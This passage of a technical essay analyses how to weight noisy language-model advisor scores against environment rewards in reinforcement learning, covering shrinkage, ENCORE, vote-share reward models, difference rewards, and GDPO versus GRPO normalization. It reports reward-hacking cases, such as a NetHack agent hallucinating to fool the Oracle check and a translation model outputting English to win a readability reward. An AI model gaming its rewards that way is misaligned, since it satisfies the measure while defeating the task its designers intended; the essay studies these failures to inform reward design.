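If all scores are equally noisy, shrinkage can't change their order. It multiplies every score's distance from the mean by the same number, as a smaller nominal coefficient would, and standardizing afterwards cancels the effect. Shrinkage therefore only helps if the designer knows which scores are noisier than others, or asked the model about some messages more often than about others.

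The weight equals the score's reliability, which is the share of its variance that isn't noise. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, differences between questions accounted for 55.3% of the variance in single ratings, and noise accounted for 44.7%. Shrinkage would therefore leave a single rating at 55% of its original distance from the mean, and the average of four ratings at 83%.

A designer estimates $\tau^2$ by subtracting the noise variance from the variance of the observed scores. If the noise variance includes only sampling noise, an error shared by all the answers is counted as a real difference. For example, if the true scores have a standard deviation of 1, the averages of 16 repeats in the first table have an observed variance of 1 + 0.64 + 0.06 = 1.70, where 0.64 comes from the shared error and 0.06 from sampling noise. A designer who subtracts only the 0.06 would keep 96% of each score's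 distance from the mean instead of the correct 59%.

Shrinkage also biases the estimate downwards when one option really is far better than the rest, as *Valuing Winners* notes. A NetHack agent's rarest discoveries are options of this kind. The paper adds that $\tau^2$ itself is hard to estimate from a small number of options, such as four attempts at one task.

#### Lower bounds

Subtracting a margin makes sense when overrating a behaviour does more damage than underrating it. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) lowers an agent's estimate of each action's value by a weighted sum of two standard deviations, one measuring disagreement within an ensemble of value estimates and the other measuring disagreement among three simulated annotators.

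Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive several such rules from one formula. If $r$ varies across an ensemble, the cautious reward is

$$\tilde r = -\beta \ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

For three reward models that score a response 2, 3 and 7, this gives 3.78 with $\beta = 10$, 2.78 with $\beta = 1$ and 2.11 with $\beta = 0.1$. The result approaches the mean of 4 as $\beta$ grows and the lowest score as $\beta$ shrinks. If the scores are normally distributed, the formula becomes $\mu - \sigma^2/(2\beta)$. In language-model training, $\beta$ is also the strength of the penalty that holds the model near its starting point, so changing $\beta$ to adjust the combined score also changes that penalty.

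The margin in this version is a multiple of the variance, so it is sensitive to the scale of the scores. If a retrained reward model spreads its scores ten times as widely, $k\sigma$ grows tenfold along with the scores, but $\sigma^2/(2\beta)$ grows a hundredfold.

Subtracting any margin lowers the average score, which gives the agent a reason to end episodes early unless the designer centres the scores again. A margin based on an ensemble is also largest in unfamiliar situations, because the reward models disagree most there. The larger margin protects against an overrated glitch, but it equally discourages the agent from entering a new part of the dungeon. Shrinkage has a milder version of the same problem, since it moves the scores of unfamiliar situations towards the average.

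As with clipping, the order matters. Both corrections have to come before any standardizing within a group because, as *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* points out, a falsely extreme score distorts the group's mean and standard deviation.

### ENCORE: less weight for doubtful criteria

When an advisor scores several criteria separately, the designer has to decide how much each should count. In *ENCORE*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3 70B rate chatbot responses on ten safety rules, such as avoiding discrimination. They measured how evenly each rule's ratings spread over the scale, using the entropy $H = -\sum_z p_z \ln p_z$, where $p_z$ is the share of responses with rating $z$. Ratings on higher-entropy rules were less accurate at predicting which response people preferred. The correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.84 on one dataset and −0.96 on another,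 though each figure rests on only ten rules.

ENCORE turns this into weights:

$$w_k = \frac{e^{-H_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/T}}$$

The setting $T$ is 2 by default, and larger values make the weights more equal. With a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B, ENCORE reached 88.5% accuracy on the safety part of a standard test for reward models, compared with 85.5% for equal weights and 84.2% for random weights. Most of the gain came from one of the five subtests, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. With a different starting model, ENCORE reached 83.1% and equal weights reached 77.7%.

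The entropy here comes from rating many different responses once each, so it mixes noise with real differences in quality. On a five-point scale, a rule that gives every response the same rating doesn't distinguish between them at all, but its entropy is zero, so it would get 2.24 times the weight of a rule that uses all five ratings equally often.

Li and colleagues also prove that training would give almost no weight to a "maximally entropic" rule. But their proof assumes that such a rule doesn't rate better responses higher. That assumption is about accuracy, not entropy, because a rule can use the whole scale evenly and still rank every response correctly.

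Part of the gain may have a simpler explanation. Ratings that spread widely influence a sum more than ratings that bunch together, so with equal weights the high-entropy rules probably counted for more than the others. Standardizing each rule's ratings first would show how much of ENCORE's advantage remains, but Li and colleagues didn't report that comparison. They also didn't train an agent with the weighted reward. For an agent's advisor, repeating the queries and giving less weight to criteria whose ratings change between repeats would be safer.

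### Vote shares as confidence

The methods so far estimate the noise and then correct the score. In *Navigating Noisy Feedback*, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024) do both by training the reward model. They describe two successive states of a game or robot simulation to a language model and ask several times whether the change from the first to the second is good. They use the share of votes for a state as the confidence that it is better.

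The reward model learns from these votes with the Bradley-Terry formula. For a vote share $c$ and a fitted probability $p$, the training loss is

$$L = -c\ln p - (1-c)\ln(1-p)$$

The training loss is lowest at $p = c$, where the score gap is $\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$. A vote of 4 to 1 gives a gap of 1.39, and a vote of 3 to 2 gives 0.41. For a vote of 5 to 0, no finite gap minimizes the loss, so the gap depends on when training stops.

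Lin and colleagues prove that evenly split votes make the two scores equal. At $c = 0.5$ the loss is $-\frac{1}{2}\ln\big(p(1-p)\big)$. This loss is smallest when $p(1-p)$ is largest, which happens only at $p = 0.5$, where the gap between the scores is zero.

The proof covers only a single pair. In a real dataset, other comparisons also constrain the two scores and can push them apart even when the pair itself is evenly split. Five votes also can't split evenly. A model that answers at random gives 3 to 2 in 62% of cases, 4 to 1 in 31% and 5 to 0 in 6%, so the votes would overstate the model's confidence on many pairs. The reward model smooths this out only if it is trained on enough similar pairs.

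The loss also affects how much the vote shares matter. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) mentions the mean absolute error as better suited to noisy labels. With that loss, the best fit to a vote of 3 to 2 is $p = 1$, the same as for 5 to 0. Following the majority makes the fit resistant to errors but loses the difference in confidence between the two votes.

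#### Rewarding the change in score

Lin and colleagues then reward the agent for the difference between successive scores:

$$r_t = \Phi(s_t) - \Phi(s_{t-1})$$

Here $\Phi$ is the reward model's score. When the advisor's output favors neither of two successive states, their scores are about equal and the reward is close to zero. The alternative, called direct reward, gives the agent the standardized score at every step. The agent then gets a reward even when the advisor's output favors neither state. For example, if both states score 1.5, the agent gets 1.5 for each.

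They tested the two on three grid mazes, with no, one or two locked doors, and on three simulated robot tasks. In the mazes they could check the language models' answers against the truth. The table shows the accuracy of each model's verdicts, followed by that of the reward model trained on them:

| Maze | Llama 3 8B | Mixtral | Llama 3 70B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No doors | 69% → 77% | 76% → 89% | 93% → 98% | 100% → 100% |
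| One door | 54% → 55% | 65% → 74% | 89% → 97% | 98% → 98% |
| Two doors | 58% → 66% | 60% → 66% | 90% → 96% | 99% → 99% |

Random guessing would be 50% accurate. The reward models were often more accurate than the labels they were trained on, even though each pair had only one vote, presumably because errors on similar states cancelled out.

With one vote per pair and a good advisor (GPT-4 or Llama 3 70B), agents in the mazes learned fastest and reached the highest returns with the difference reward. With Mixtral or Llama 3 8B, no agent learned to solve the mazes with doors. In the robot tasks, the difference and direct rewards mostly performed similarly, but direct reward did better in some cases with the two weaker advisors. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the hopping robot's prompt, which asked the models to compare speeds and led the weaker ones to favour going faster over simply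 moving forward. Such an error recurs on every query, so more votes wouldn't have removed it.

#### Ten votes at 60% accuracy

Lin and colleagues tested how many votes an unreliable advisor needs by starting with correct verdicts for the two-door maze and flipping some at random. At 60% accuracy, agents with one vote per pair earned a return of about zero, while those with ten votes per pair came close to the best possible return.

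Random flips are the easiest kind of error for voting to handle. If an advisor has a 60% chance of being right on every query, ten votes bring its average close to 6 to 4 for the better state on every pair. An advisor that is always right on 60% of the pairs and always wrong on the rest has the same overall accuracy, but it gives a unanimous wrong verdict on 40% of the pairs, and the method treats those verdicts as its most certain answers. Asking in both orders would expose some of these errors, but Lin and colleagues always ask about the change from the earlier state to the later one.

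One test used real answers from Mixtral, the model with the most inconsistent rankings, with five votes per pair. It covered the no-door and one-door mazes and two of the robot tasks. Agents trained on the difference reward with five votes learned fastest and performed best at the end in all four tasks, with the largest improvement in the one-door maze. So at least some of Mixtral's errors vary between queries. The test did not include the hopping robot, where the fault lay in the prompt.

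Taking five votes per pair also requires five times as many answers. If the errors are independent, asking once about five times as many pairs would average out just as much noise and cover more states. The experiments don't compare these two approaches.

*Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with Error-Prone Language Models* (Lin, 2025), a master's thesis, extends the method to teams of agents. One test, in a task with two switches, again used random flips to simulate errors. At 80% accuracy, four votes per pair raised the return to the best possible level. In another test, a compressed version of Llama 3.1 70B reached the best return with two votes per pair. In a third task, where pistons push a ball, GPT-4o gave slightly worse advice than the Llama models because it handled the physics poorly, so a larger model isn't always the better choice.

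#### The step penalty and the missing discount factor

Lin and colleagues present the difference reward as a way to avoid normalization, thresholds and step penalties. But in their experiments they subtract a constant step penalty in every task except one, which has its own penalty, and they call such a penalty essential.

Without discounting, the intermediate scores in the difference reward cancel, so a 10-step route and a 500-step route to the same goal earn the same reward. Only a penalty or a discount gives the agent a reason to prefer the shorter one. The size of the penalty mattered less than it did for direct reward, where many values prevented the agent from learning at all. A discount of 0.99 also worked. Lin and colleagues ran this comparison with error-free rankings, so it shows that the difference reward is easier to tune even without noise.

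The difference reward resembles potential-based shaping, except that shaping multiplies the new state's potential by $\gamma$. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged and that an added term of any other form can change it in some environments. Lecture slides by Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give a short proof of the first result. Shaping lowers the value of every action in state $s$ by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, so the best action stays the best. Klassen also describes a 1998 experiment in which a simulated cyclist, rewarded for riding towards the goal but not penalized for riding away, learned to ride in circles.

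Lin and colleagues leave out the factor $\gamma$. For an episode that ends after $T$ steps, their rewards then have the discounted sum

$$-\Phi(s_0) + (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\gamma^{t-1}\Phi(s_t) + \gamma^{T-1}\Phi(s_T)$$

The agent can't change the first term. The middle term is the direct reward multiplied by $1-\gamma$. The last term is what the agent would collect, with the same multiplier, if it kept receiving the final state's score forever. So apart from the step penalty, the difference reward has the same best policy as a direct reward that continues after the episode ends.

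That can matter a great deal, because positive scores at every step encourage the agent to put off finishing, as a constant offset does. With the difference reward, the agent earns nothing by waiting next to the goal and earns the rise in score by finishing. The difference reward also did better in the mazes when the rankings contained no errors, so at least part of its advantage is unrelated to noise.

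Restoring the factor wouldn't improve these experiments, because the agents received no reward from the environment. With $\gamma$ restored and a final potential of zero, every policy would have the same return, $-\Phi(s_0)$, apart from the step penalty, so the agents could learn only from that penalty.

In a composite reward, the missing factor can do harm. Say an agent starts in a state that scores 0 and can either move to a state that scores 10 and stay there, or collect an environment reward worth 5 in a place that scores 0:

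| Formula | Stay in the high-scoring state | Collect the environment's reward |
|---|---|---|
| $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ | **10** | 5 |
| $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ | 0 | **5** |

Without the factor $\gamma$, the advisor's score can decide the outcome, depending on the scale of $\Phi$. That scale comes partly from the unanimous votes, whose gaps have no natural limit. With the factor, the agent loses 0.1 at every step it stays, and over time these losses cancel the 9.9 it earned on arrival. A designer who wants the advisor only to speed up learning should include $\gamma$, while one who wants its scores to add preferences still has to choose a scale.

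## How much influence the advisor ends up with

A nominal coefficient of 0.1 can give the advisor almost no influence or nearly all of it, depending on the normalized scores. Two useful measures of the advisor's effective weight are the share of the variation in the composite reward that comes from the advisor and the coefficient at which the agent starts to prefer different behaviour.

### The advisor's share of the variance

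Let $e$ be the return an episode earns from the environment and $a$ the return it earns from the advisor. The composite return is $R = e + \lambda a$, and its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = \sigma_e^2 + \lambda^2\sigma_a^2 + 2\lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}(e,a)$$

The covariance is positive if episodes that do well on one term tend to do well on the other. *CorrGRPO* (2026) proves that this identity also holds exactly for any finite group of attempts, provided the variances and the covariance use the same attempts and the same divisor. A designer can therefore compute it from training logs. Splitting the covariance equally between the two terms gives the advisor's share:

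$$S = \frac{\lambda^2\sigma_a^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}(e,a)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)}$$

The environment's share is $1-S$. If both terms have a standard deviation of 1 and the coefficient is 0.5, the advisor's share is 20% when the terms are uncorrelated, 29% when their correlation is 0.5, and zero when it is −0.5. Agreement with the environment therefore increases the advisor's share. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) likewise notes that positively correlated rewards in general raise each other's covariance with the total. The advisor's share can fall below zero if the coefficient is smaller or the correlation more negative than in the zero-share example, which means that the composite return tends to be lower when the advisor's scores are higher.

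The calculation should use whole episodes, because per-step variance doesn't reflect a constant offset, which adds more total reward to longer episodes.

### The coefficient at which the choice changes

Suppose outcome A earns more from the environment and outcome B scores higher with the advisor. The agent switches from A to B when the coefficient exceeds

$$\lambda^* = \frac{e_A - e_B}{a_B - a_A}$$

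Take five made-up outcomes, where each is the result of one possible policy. The table gives the advisor's raw scores and four transformations of them:

| Outcome | Environment's reward | Raw score | Standardized | Standardized, clipped at ±1 | Rank from 0 to 1 | 1 if the score is at least 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 6 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| B | 0.8 | 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
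| C | 0.5 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| D | 0.2 | 4 | −1.5 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 10 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a coefficient of zero, the agent chooses A. As the coefficient rises, the choice moves to B and then, in most cases, to E. C and D never win, because B is at least as good as either on both terms. The next table shows where the choice changes, and where it would change if we first rescaled each version of the scores to a standard deviation of 1:

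| Advisor's term | A to B | B to E | Standard deviation | A to B, rescaled | B to E, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Standardized | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Standardized and clipped | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.71 | 0.14 | 1.13 |
| Ranks | 0.4 | 3.2 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 1.13 |
| Threshold at 7 | 0.2 | never | 0.49 | 0.10 | never |

At a coefficient of 0.5, an agent using raw scores chooses E, which earns no reward from the environment, while an agent using any of the other versions of the scores chooses B. At 0.3, an agent using ranks still chooses A, and all the others choose B. A paper that compares these transformations at one fixed coefficient would therefore mostly compare their effective weights.

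Matching the standard deviations removes the difference between raw and standardized scores, because they differ only in scale. It also removes the difference between clipped scores and ranks, but only because the ranks in this example are half the clipped scores plus 0.5. The remaining differences come from the relative spacing of the scores. Clipping pulls E closer to B, so the advisor needs a larger coefficient to make the agent switch from B to E. The threshold gives B and E the same reward, so no coefficient can cause that switch. Clipping and the threshold also make the gap between A and B a larger part of the total spread, so after rescaling the agent switches from A to B at a smaller coefficient. No single correction to the coefficient can undo both effects, because they shift the two switches in opposite directions.

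The two measures of influence can also differ. At the point where the choice moves from A to B, the advisor supplies 17% of the variance with raw scores but only about 1% with the threshold. An advisor that supplies little of the variance can therefore still change behaviour, especially when the environment's reward barely separates the best outcomes.

Standardizing also lets the score of an option the agent would never choose change the advisor's influence. Suppose D is such an option, and a glitch gives it a raw score of −6 instead of 4. The ranks stay the same, but the standard deviation rises from 2 to 5.7, and the points at which the agent's choice changes move from 0.2 and 0.8 to about 0.57 and 2.26. This cuts the advisor's influence on the choice among the other options by almost two thirds.

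Outcome E wins at high coefficients because its advisor score makes up for an environment reward of zero. *RVPO* (2026) notes that this can still happen when each reward is standardized separately. A weighted sum of this sort cannot rule out task failure at every coefficient, which is a problem if failure is unacceptable.

B is not the best outcome under either term alone. Klissarov and colleagues found an example of this in the NetHack task of reaching the Oracle. The game's check for success accepts any nearby character that looks like the Oracle, so an agent trained on both rewards learned to kill a yellow mold, eat its corpse and hallucinate until another monster took on the Oracle's appearance. Agents trained only on the game's reward never found this trick. With the advisor's reward, the agent learned to survive long enough to use the trick, which then earned it the game's reward.

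### Reliability and influence

Part of the advisor's weight goes to noise. Write a score as $s = \mu + \tau u + \sigma\nu$, where $u$ is true quality and $\nu$ is noise, independent of each other and each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The score's standard deviation is $\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$ and its reliability is $\rho = \tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$. Standardizing the score and multiplying it by a coefficient $w$ gives

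$$w\,\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}} = w\sqrt{\rho}\;u \;+\; w\sqrt{1-\rho}\;\nu$$

So true quality enters the composite reward with weight $w\sqrt\rho$ and noise with weight $w\sqrt{1-\rho}$:

| Reliability | Weight of quality | Weight of noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 $w$ | 0 |
| 0.83 | 0.91 $w$ | 0.41 $w$ |
| 0.55 | 0.74 $w$ | 0.67 $w$ |
| 0.25 | 0.50 $w$ | 0.87 $w$ |

The second and third rows correspond, respectively, to the average of four ratings and a single rating in *The Coin Flip Judge?*. Averaging four ratings therefore reduces the weight of noise by about 40% and raises the weight of quality by 23%, with no change in the coefficient. An experiment that compares one query with four at the same coefficient changes both weights. Some of the benefit it finds may come from the greater weight on quality, which the designer could also have gotten by raising the coefficient.

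With raw scores, extra noise leaves the weight of quality at $\lambda\tau$ but increases the total spread, so a noisier advisor has more influence overall. Standardizing the scores fixes the total spread, so extra noise reduces the weight of quality instead.

A designer could divide the coefficient by $\sqrt\rho$ to restore the weight of quality. At a reliability of 0.25, this doubles the coefficient, and noise then has 1.73 times the weight of quality. Shrinkage instead reduces the weight of quality further, to $w\rho$, because in these units it multiplies the standardized score by another $\sqrt\rho$.

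The effect of the noise depends on whether the advisor scores each attempt anew. If it does, the noise averages out over many attempts and only $w\sqrt\rho$ affects which outcome is best. In the five-outcome example, if the standardized scores were the true qualities and the advisor's reliability were 0.55, the choice would change at coefficients of 0.27 and 1.08 instead of 0.2 and 0.8.

A reward model makes the same error every time, so its errors become part of the agent's objective. In the same example with a coefficient of 0.1, A should beat B comfortably, but the reward model's errors would have about a 9% chance of putting B ahead. With a coefficient of 0.2, that chance rises to 39%. More training doesn't help, because the agent is correctly maximizing a reward that contains the error.

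### Normalizing the sum or each term

An algorithm such as GRPO standardizes within a group of attempts, and the designer can apply this step to the sum of the rewards or to each reward before adding them. The two orders give the advisor different weights. Take a coefficient of 0.1 and three groups of four attempts, where the task's outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

| Outcomes | Advisor's scores | Advisor's weight relative to the outcome's, normalizing the sum | The same, normalizing each term |
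|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 4, 6, 6, 8 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 7, 7, 7, 8 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 7, 7, 7, 8 | advisor alone, full-sized update | advisor alone, update a tenth as large |

When we normalize the sum, the advisor's relative weight is $\lambda\sigma_a/\sigma_e$, so it depends on how widely the scores spread in that group. When we normalize each term separately, the weight is always $\lambda$.

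The last row matters most for an agent that rarely succeeds. When all outcomes are equal, normalizing the sum cancels the coefficient, which is how a tiny bonus dominated training in Wang's household tasks. Normalizing each term separately keeps the coefficient, because equal outcomes contribute zero and the advisor's standardized scores are still multiplied by 0.1. But some versions also divide the final advantages by a standard deviation computed over the whole batch, which cancels the coefficient again if no group in the batch contains both a success and a failure.

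Normalizing each term doesn't solve the problem of small spreads, since the 8 in the second group still gets at least as large a standardized score as the 8 in the first.

*Two is better than one* (2026) compares normalizing two rewards separately before adding them with normalizing their sum. It trains a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with each method, changing only how the advantage is computed and keeping the same prompts, optimizer and random seeds. Both methods produce advantages with a standard deviation of about 1, so larger updates can't explain a difference. Accuracy peaked and stayed there when the rewards were normalized separately, but peaked early and drifted down when their sum was normalized. The paper gives the same explanation as the table, that the reward with the lower variance loses weight in a raw sum in proportion to the ratio of the standard deviations.

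### GDPO

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a method from the chipmaker NVIDIA, standardize each reward within the group, add the results with their coefficients, and then normalize the total over the whole batch:

$$A_{\text{sum}} = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_k - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}, \qquad \hat A = \frac{A_{\text{sum}} - \mu_{\text{batch}}}{\sigma_{\text{batch}} + \varepsilon}$$

Without the batch step, some of their training runs failed to converge.

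The argument for normalizing each reward before adding them is that normalizing the sum loses information. Suppose two attempts are each scored on two requirements, with a reward of 0 or 1 for each. GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 whether the attempts' totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2, so an attempt that satisfies both requirements gets no more credit than one that satisfies only one. With separate normalization, totals of 0 and 2 give advantages of −1.41 and 1.41.

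Another of the paper's examples doesn't work as described. Three attempts earn 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on the other, so every total is 1, GRPO's advantages are all zero, and the agent learns nothing from them. Liu and colleagues write that GDPO would give non-zero advantages. That is true of each reward by itself, but the second reward is 1 minus the first, so with equal coefficients the two standardized rewards cancel exactly. They also count many more distinct possible advantages under GDPO than under GRPO. With a noisy advisor, this is weak evidence that GDPO is better, since random errors create distinct values too.

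The experiments are more informative. In the tool-calling task, a language model learns to call software functions and gets up to 3 points for a correct call (down to −3 for a wrong one) and 1 point for the right format. In the maths task, it gets 1 point for a correct answer and 1 point for staying within 4,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The table gives results in per cent on a function-calling benchmark and on AIME, a difficult maths competition:

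| Task and model | Accuracy, GRPO → GDPO | Second requirement, GRPO → GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 30.2 → 32.8 | correct format 76.3 → 80.7 |
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5 3B | 39.2 → 40.9 | correct format 81.6 → 82.2 |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 23.1 → 29.4 | too long 10.8 → 6.5 |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1 7B | 50.2 → 53.1 | too long 2.1 → 0.2 |
| AIME, Qwen3 4B | 54.6 → 56.9 | too long 2.5 → 0.1 |

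GDPO did better in every row. The tool-calling figures are averages of five runs. On AIME, though, all three models were more accurate before training (29.8%, 55.4% and 63.7%), so both methods made answers shorter but less accurate, and accuracy fell less with GDPO. On easier maths tests the differences were mostly small, and GRPO did slightly better in several cases.

Liu and colleagues also tried GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. On the smaller tool-calling model, accuracy was close to ordinary GRPO's (29.3%), but no answer had the correct format. Removing the division keeps the relative weight of the two rewards within a group the same, but it shrinks the updates from groups whose attempts differ only in format, because the format reward spans 1 point while the other spans 6. This may be why the model never learned the format. A model could likewise fail to learn from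 an advisor whose scores have a small range, and a batch-wide divisor wouldn't remove that risk.

#### Lowering a coefficient without changing behaviour

The most useful result for judging nominal coefficients comes from the 7-billion-parameter maths model. Liu and colleagues kept the correctness coefficient at 1 and lowered the length coefficient from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. At 0.75 and 0.5, the share of AIME answers over the length limit changed by at most 1.3 percentage points and didn't consistently rise as the coefficient fell. The share was clearly higher only at 0.25.

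They attribute this to the difference in difficulty. Any model can learn to stop early, and these models reached nearly the maximum length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness dropped. Suppose a short answer to some problem is correct 30 percentage points less often than a long one, and the raw rewards are simply added. Short answers then earn more at any length coefficient above 0.3, the switching coefficient, so lowering the coefficient from 1 to 0.5 doesn't change which answer earns more. Similarly, halving the coefficient of an advisor whose approval is easy to get may have no visible effect, and the designer could wrongly conclude that the advisor has little influence.

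Their remedy was to give the length reward only when the answer is also correct. With GDPO, this raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model's accuracy, while the share of answers that were too long rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. With this change, lowering the coefficient also had a steady effect. With GRPO, accuracy rose to 53.3%, but 29.2% of the answers were too long.

This remedy suits an advisor that judges style or efficiency, but not one like Motif's, which is meant to guide an agent that hasn't succeeded yet. If the advisor's term counted only after success, an agent that never reached the Oracle would receive no reward from it.

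Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on a coding task, first using two rewards and then three. With two rewards, GDPO's test pass rate was 1 to 3 percentage points higher than GRPO's. With three, the pass rates were about equal, but GDPO's programs had fewer bugs and fewer of its answers were too long.

### MO-GRPO

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, published a similar method a few months earlier. It also standardizes each reward within the group and adds the results, but without the final normalization over the batch. They derive how strongly each reward $R_i$ correlates with the advantage for very large groups. If GRPO normalizes the sum of $K$ rewards, the correlation is

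$$\mathrm{Corr}(R_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + \sum_{j\ne i}\mathrm{Cov}(R_i,R_j)}{\sigma_i\,\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the sum. For uncorrelated rewards this is $\sigma_i/\sigma$, so a reward with five times the spread has five times the correlation. If each reward has its own normalization and the rewards are uncorrelated, every correlation is $1/\sqrt K$.

When two standardized rewards with correlation $r$ are added, each has a correlation of $\sqrt{(1+r)/2}$ with the sum. This is 0.71 at $r=0$ and 0.5 at $r=-0.5$, and it approaches zero as $r$ approaches −1. The two rewards always have equal influence, but that influence is small when they conflict strongly.

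That may have happened in one of the experiments. Ichihara and colleagues trained two chatbots on a reward model that tends to score long answers higher and a reward for matching a reference answer's length. On Qwen, GRPO raised the reward model's score from 5.55 to 5.81 and lowered the length score from 0.42 to 0.36. MO-GRPO ended at 5.51 and 0.44, almost where it started. The researchers describe staying close to the starting point as the best behaviour for such opposed rewards, but a designer who adds an advisor usually wants something to change.

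#### Translations that stopped being translations

In their main experiment, three small language models translated English into Japanese. One reward, BLEURT, measures accuracy by comparison with a reference translation. The other, jReadability, measures how easy a Japanese text is to read, and its scores varied more. GPT-4o-mini then compared the results with translations by the untrained models:

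| Model | Win rate, GRPO | GRPO without the division | MO-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina | 66.0% | 68.4% | 76.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 53.0% | 69.6% | 88.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35.6% | 42.6% | 68.8% |

With GRPO, Llama learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually Japanese altogether. One output was a simplified English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability. When Llama was trained to translate into Chinese using a different readability measure, 69% of its outputs with GRPO weren't in Chinese, compared with 15% before training and 6% with MO-GRPO.

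When Ichihara and colleagues repaired the reward by adding a large penalty for text in the wrong language, GRPO's share of non-Chinese outputs fell to 1.2% and its win rate rose from 33% to 72%, close to MO-GRPO's 74%. Much of the damage therefore came from a measure that rewarded English text, and the measure's high variance made it worse.

They also estimated each reward's mean and standard deviation once, on an older set of translations, and kept them fixed. This also prevented the collapse, and MO-GRPO was only slightly better. Putting the rewards on a sensible relative scale therefore seems to matter more than recomputing that scale for every group. Training was unstable when the fixed statistics came from other sets of texts, so they have to come from similar material. Motif also uses fixed statistics, taken from games that an earlier agent played.

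#### A test in which the largest reward was the noisiest

The third experiment bears most directly on noisy advisors, although its authors present it as a problem of scale. An agent repeatedly chooses among 50 options. Each option $k$ has a hidden value $\mu_k$, and three rewards report it with noise of different sizes:

$$R_1 = \mu_k + 10\,\nu_1, \qquad R_2 = \mu_k + \nu_2 - 0.1R_1, \qquad R_3 = \mu_k + 0.1\,\nu_3$$

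The hidden values and the three noise terms all have a standard deviation of 1. MO-GRPO found a better policy faster than GRPO, with or without GRPO's division. Ichihara and colleagues conclude that GRPO neglects low-variance rewards.

On average, all three rewards are highest for the same option, so an agent that did well on $R_1$ would do well on all three. But noise makes some of them much less reliable than others. For options chosen at random, the formulas give reliabilities of 1% for $R_1$, about 29% for $R_2$ and about 99% for $R_3$. The raw sum has a reliability of only 9%, because the noise in $R_1$ dominates it. Standardizing each reward separately before adding them raises the sum's reliability to about 84%.

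Standardizing helped so much because the noisiest reward also had the largest spread. If the reliable reward had the large spread and the noisy one the small spread, the raw sum would have been nearly free of noise, and standardizing would have made it worse. A designer can't tell from spread alone which case applies. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights can cause problems when reward models differ in reliability, and suggest confidence-based weights as future work.

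### When separate normalization gives the advisor too much

If all $K$ rewards are uncorrelated and have equal coefficients after standardizing, each supplies $1/K$ of the variance. With four advisors and one environment reward, the environment reward supplies only 20%. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from training language models, describes this kind of dilution. It reports on four variants of GDPO, the simplest with five rewards. None beat a baseline that adds the other rewards only when a correctness condition is met. It attributes two of the failures to dilution, but another variant ran out of memory and the fourth was unstable, so not all four failures are evidence against the method. Dilution is still a risk for any designer who standardizes every term and leaves the coefficients equal.

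Rare successes have a similar effect even with a single advisor. *Make Sparse Rewards Count* (2026) shows that under idealized GDPO, a reward's contribution to the total squared advantage is proportional to the share of groups in which that reward varies at all. Suppose the outcomes differ in 5% of the groups and the advisor's scores differ in all of them. If the two terms are uncorrelated, the advisor's share of the squared advantages is:

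| Coefficient | In a group where both vary | Over the whole batch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 17% |

The designer may welcome this while the agent is still searching for its first successes. But the coefficient gives no hint of it.

Separate normalization can still work well when neither reward should dominate. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) trained an image generator on two scores, one for following the prompt and one that predicts human preferences. Training on either score alone lowered the other, while training on both with GDPO, which normalizes each separately, raised them by 10.5% and 3.5%.

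### The coefficients in Motif and ONI

Klissarov and colleagues multiply each term by a coefficient, and only the ratio of the two coefficients affects which policy is best. When the task was to maximize the game score, they kept the advisor's coefficient at 0.1 and varied the game's. Performance was best when the game's coefficient was also about 0.1. As they raised it further, performance tended to fall and eventually matched that of an agent with no advisor.

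The advisor's term is in standard deviations and the game's is in points, so equal coefficients don't give them equal influence. With equal coefficients, one point of game score counts as much as the first appearance of a message one standard deviation above the mean. The sweep doesn't show what share of the variance either term supplied. Raising one coefficient while holding the other fixed also changes both the balance between the terms and the size of the total reward, and a larger reward can disturb learning by itself. Still, the end of the curve is what we would expect if the game's reward came to outweigh the advisor's.

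The other tasks use very different settings. The game's reward of 50 for reaching a goal has a coefficient of 10, so success is worth 500. Zheng and colleagues use the same factors for the game's reward in ONI (0.1 for the game score and 10 for the rest), but they chose other coefficients for the advisor:

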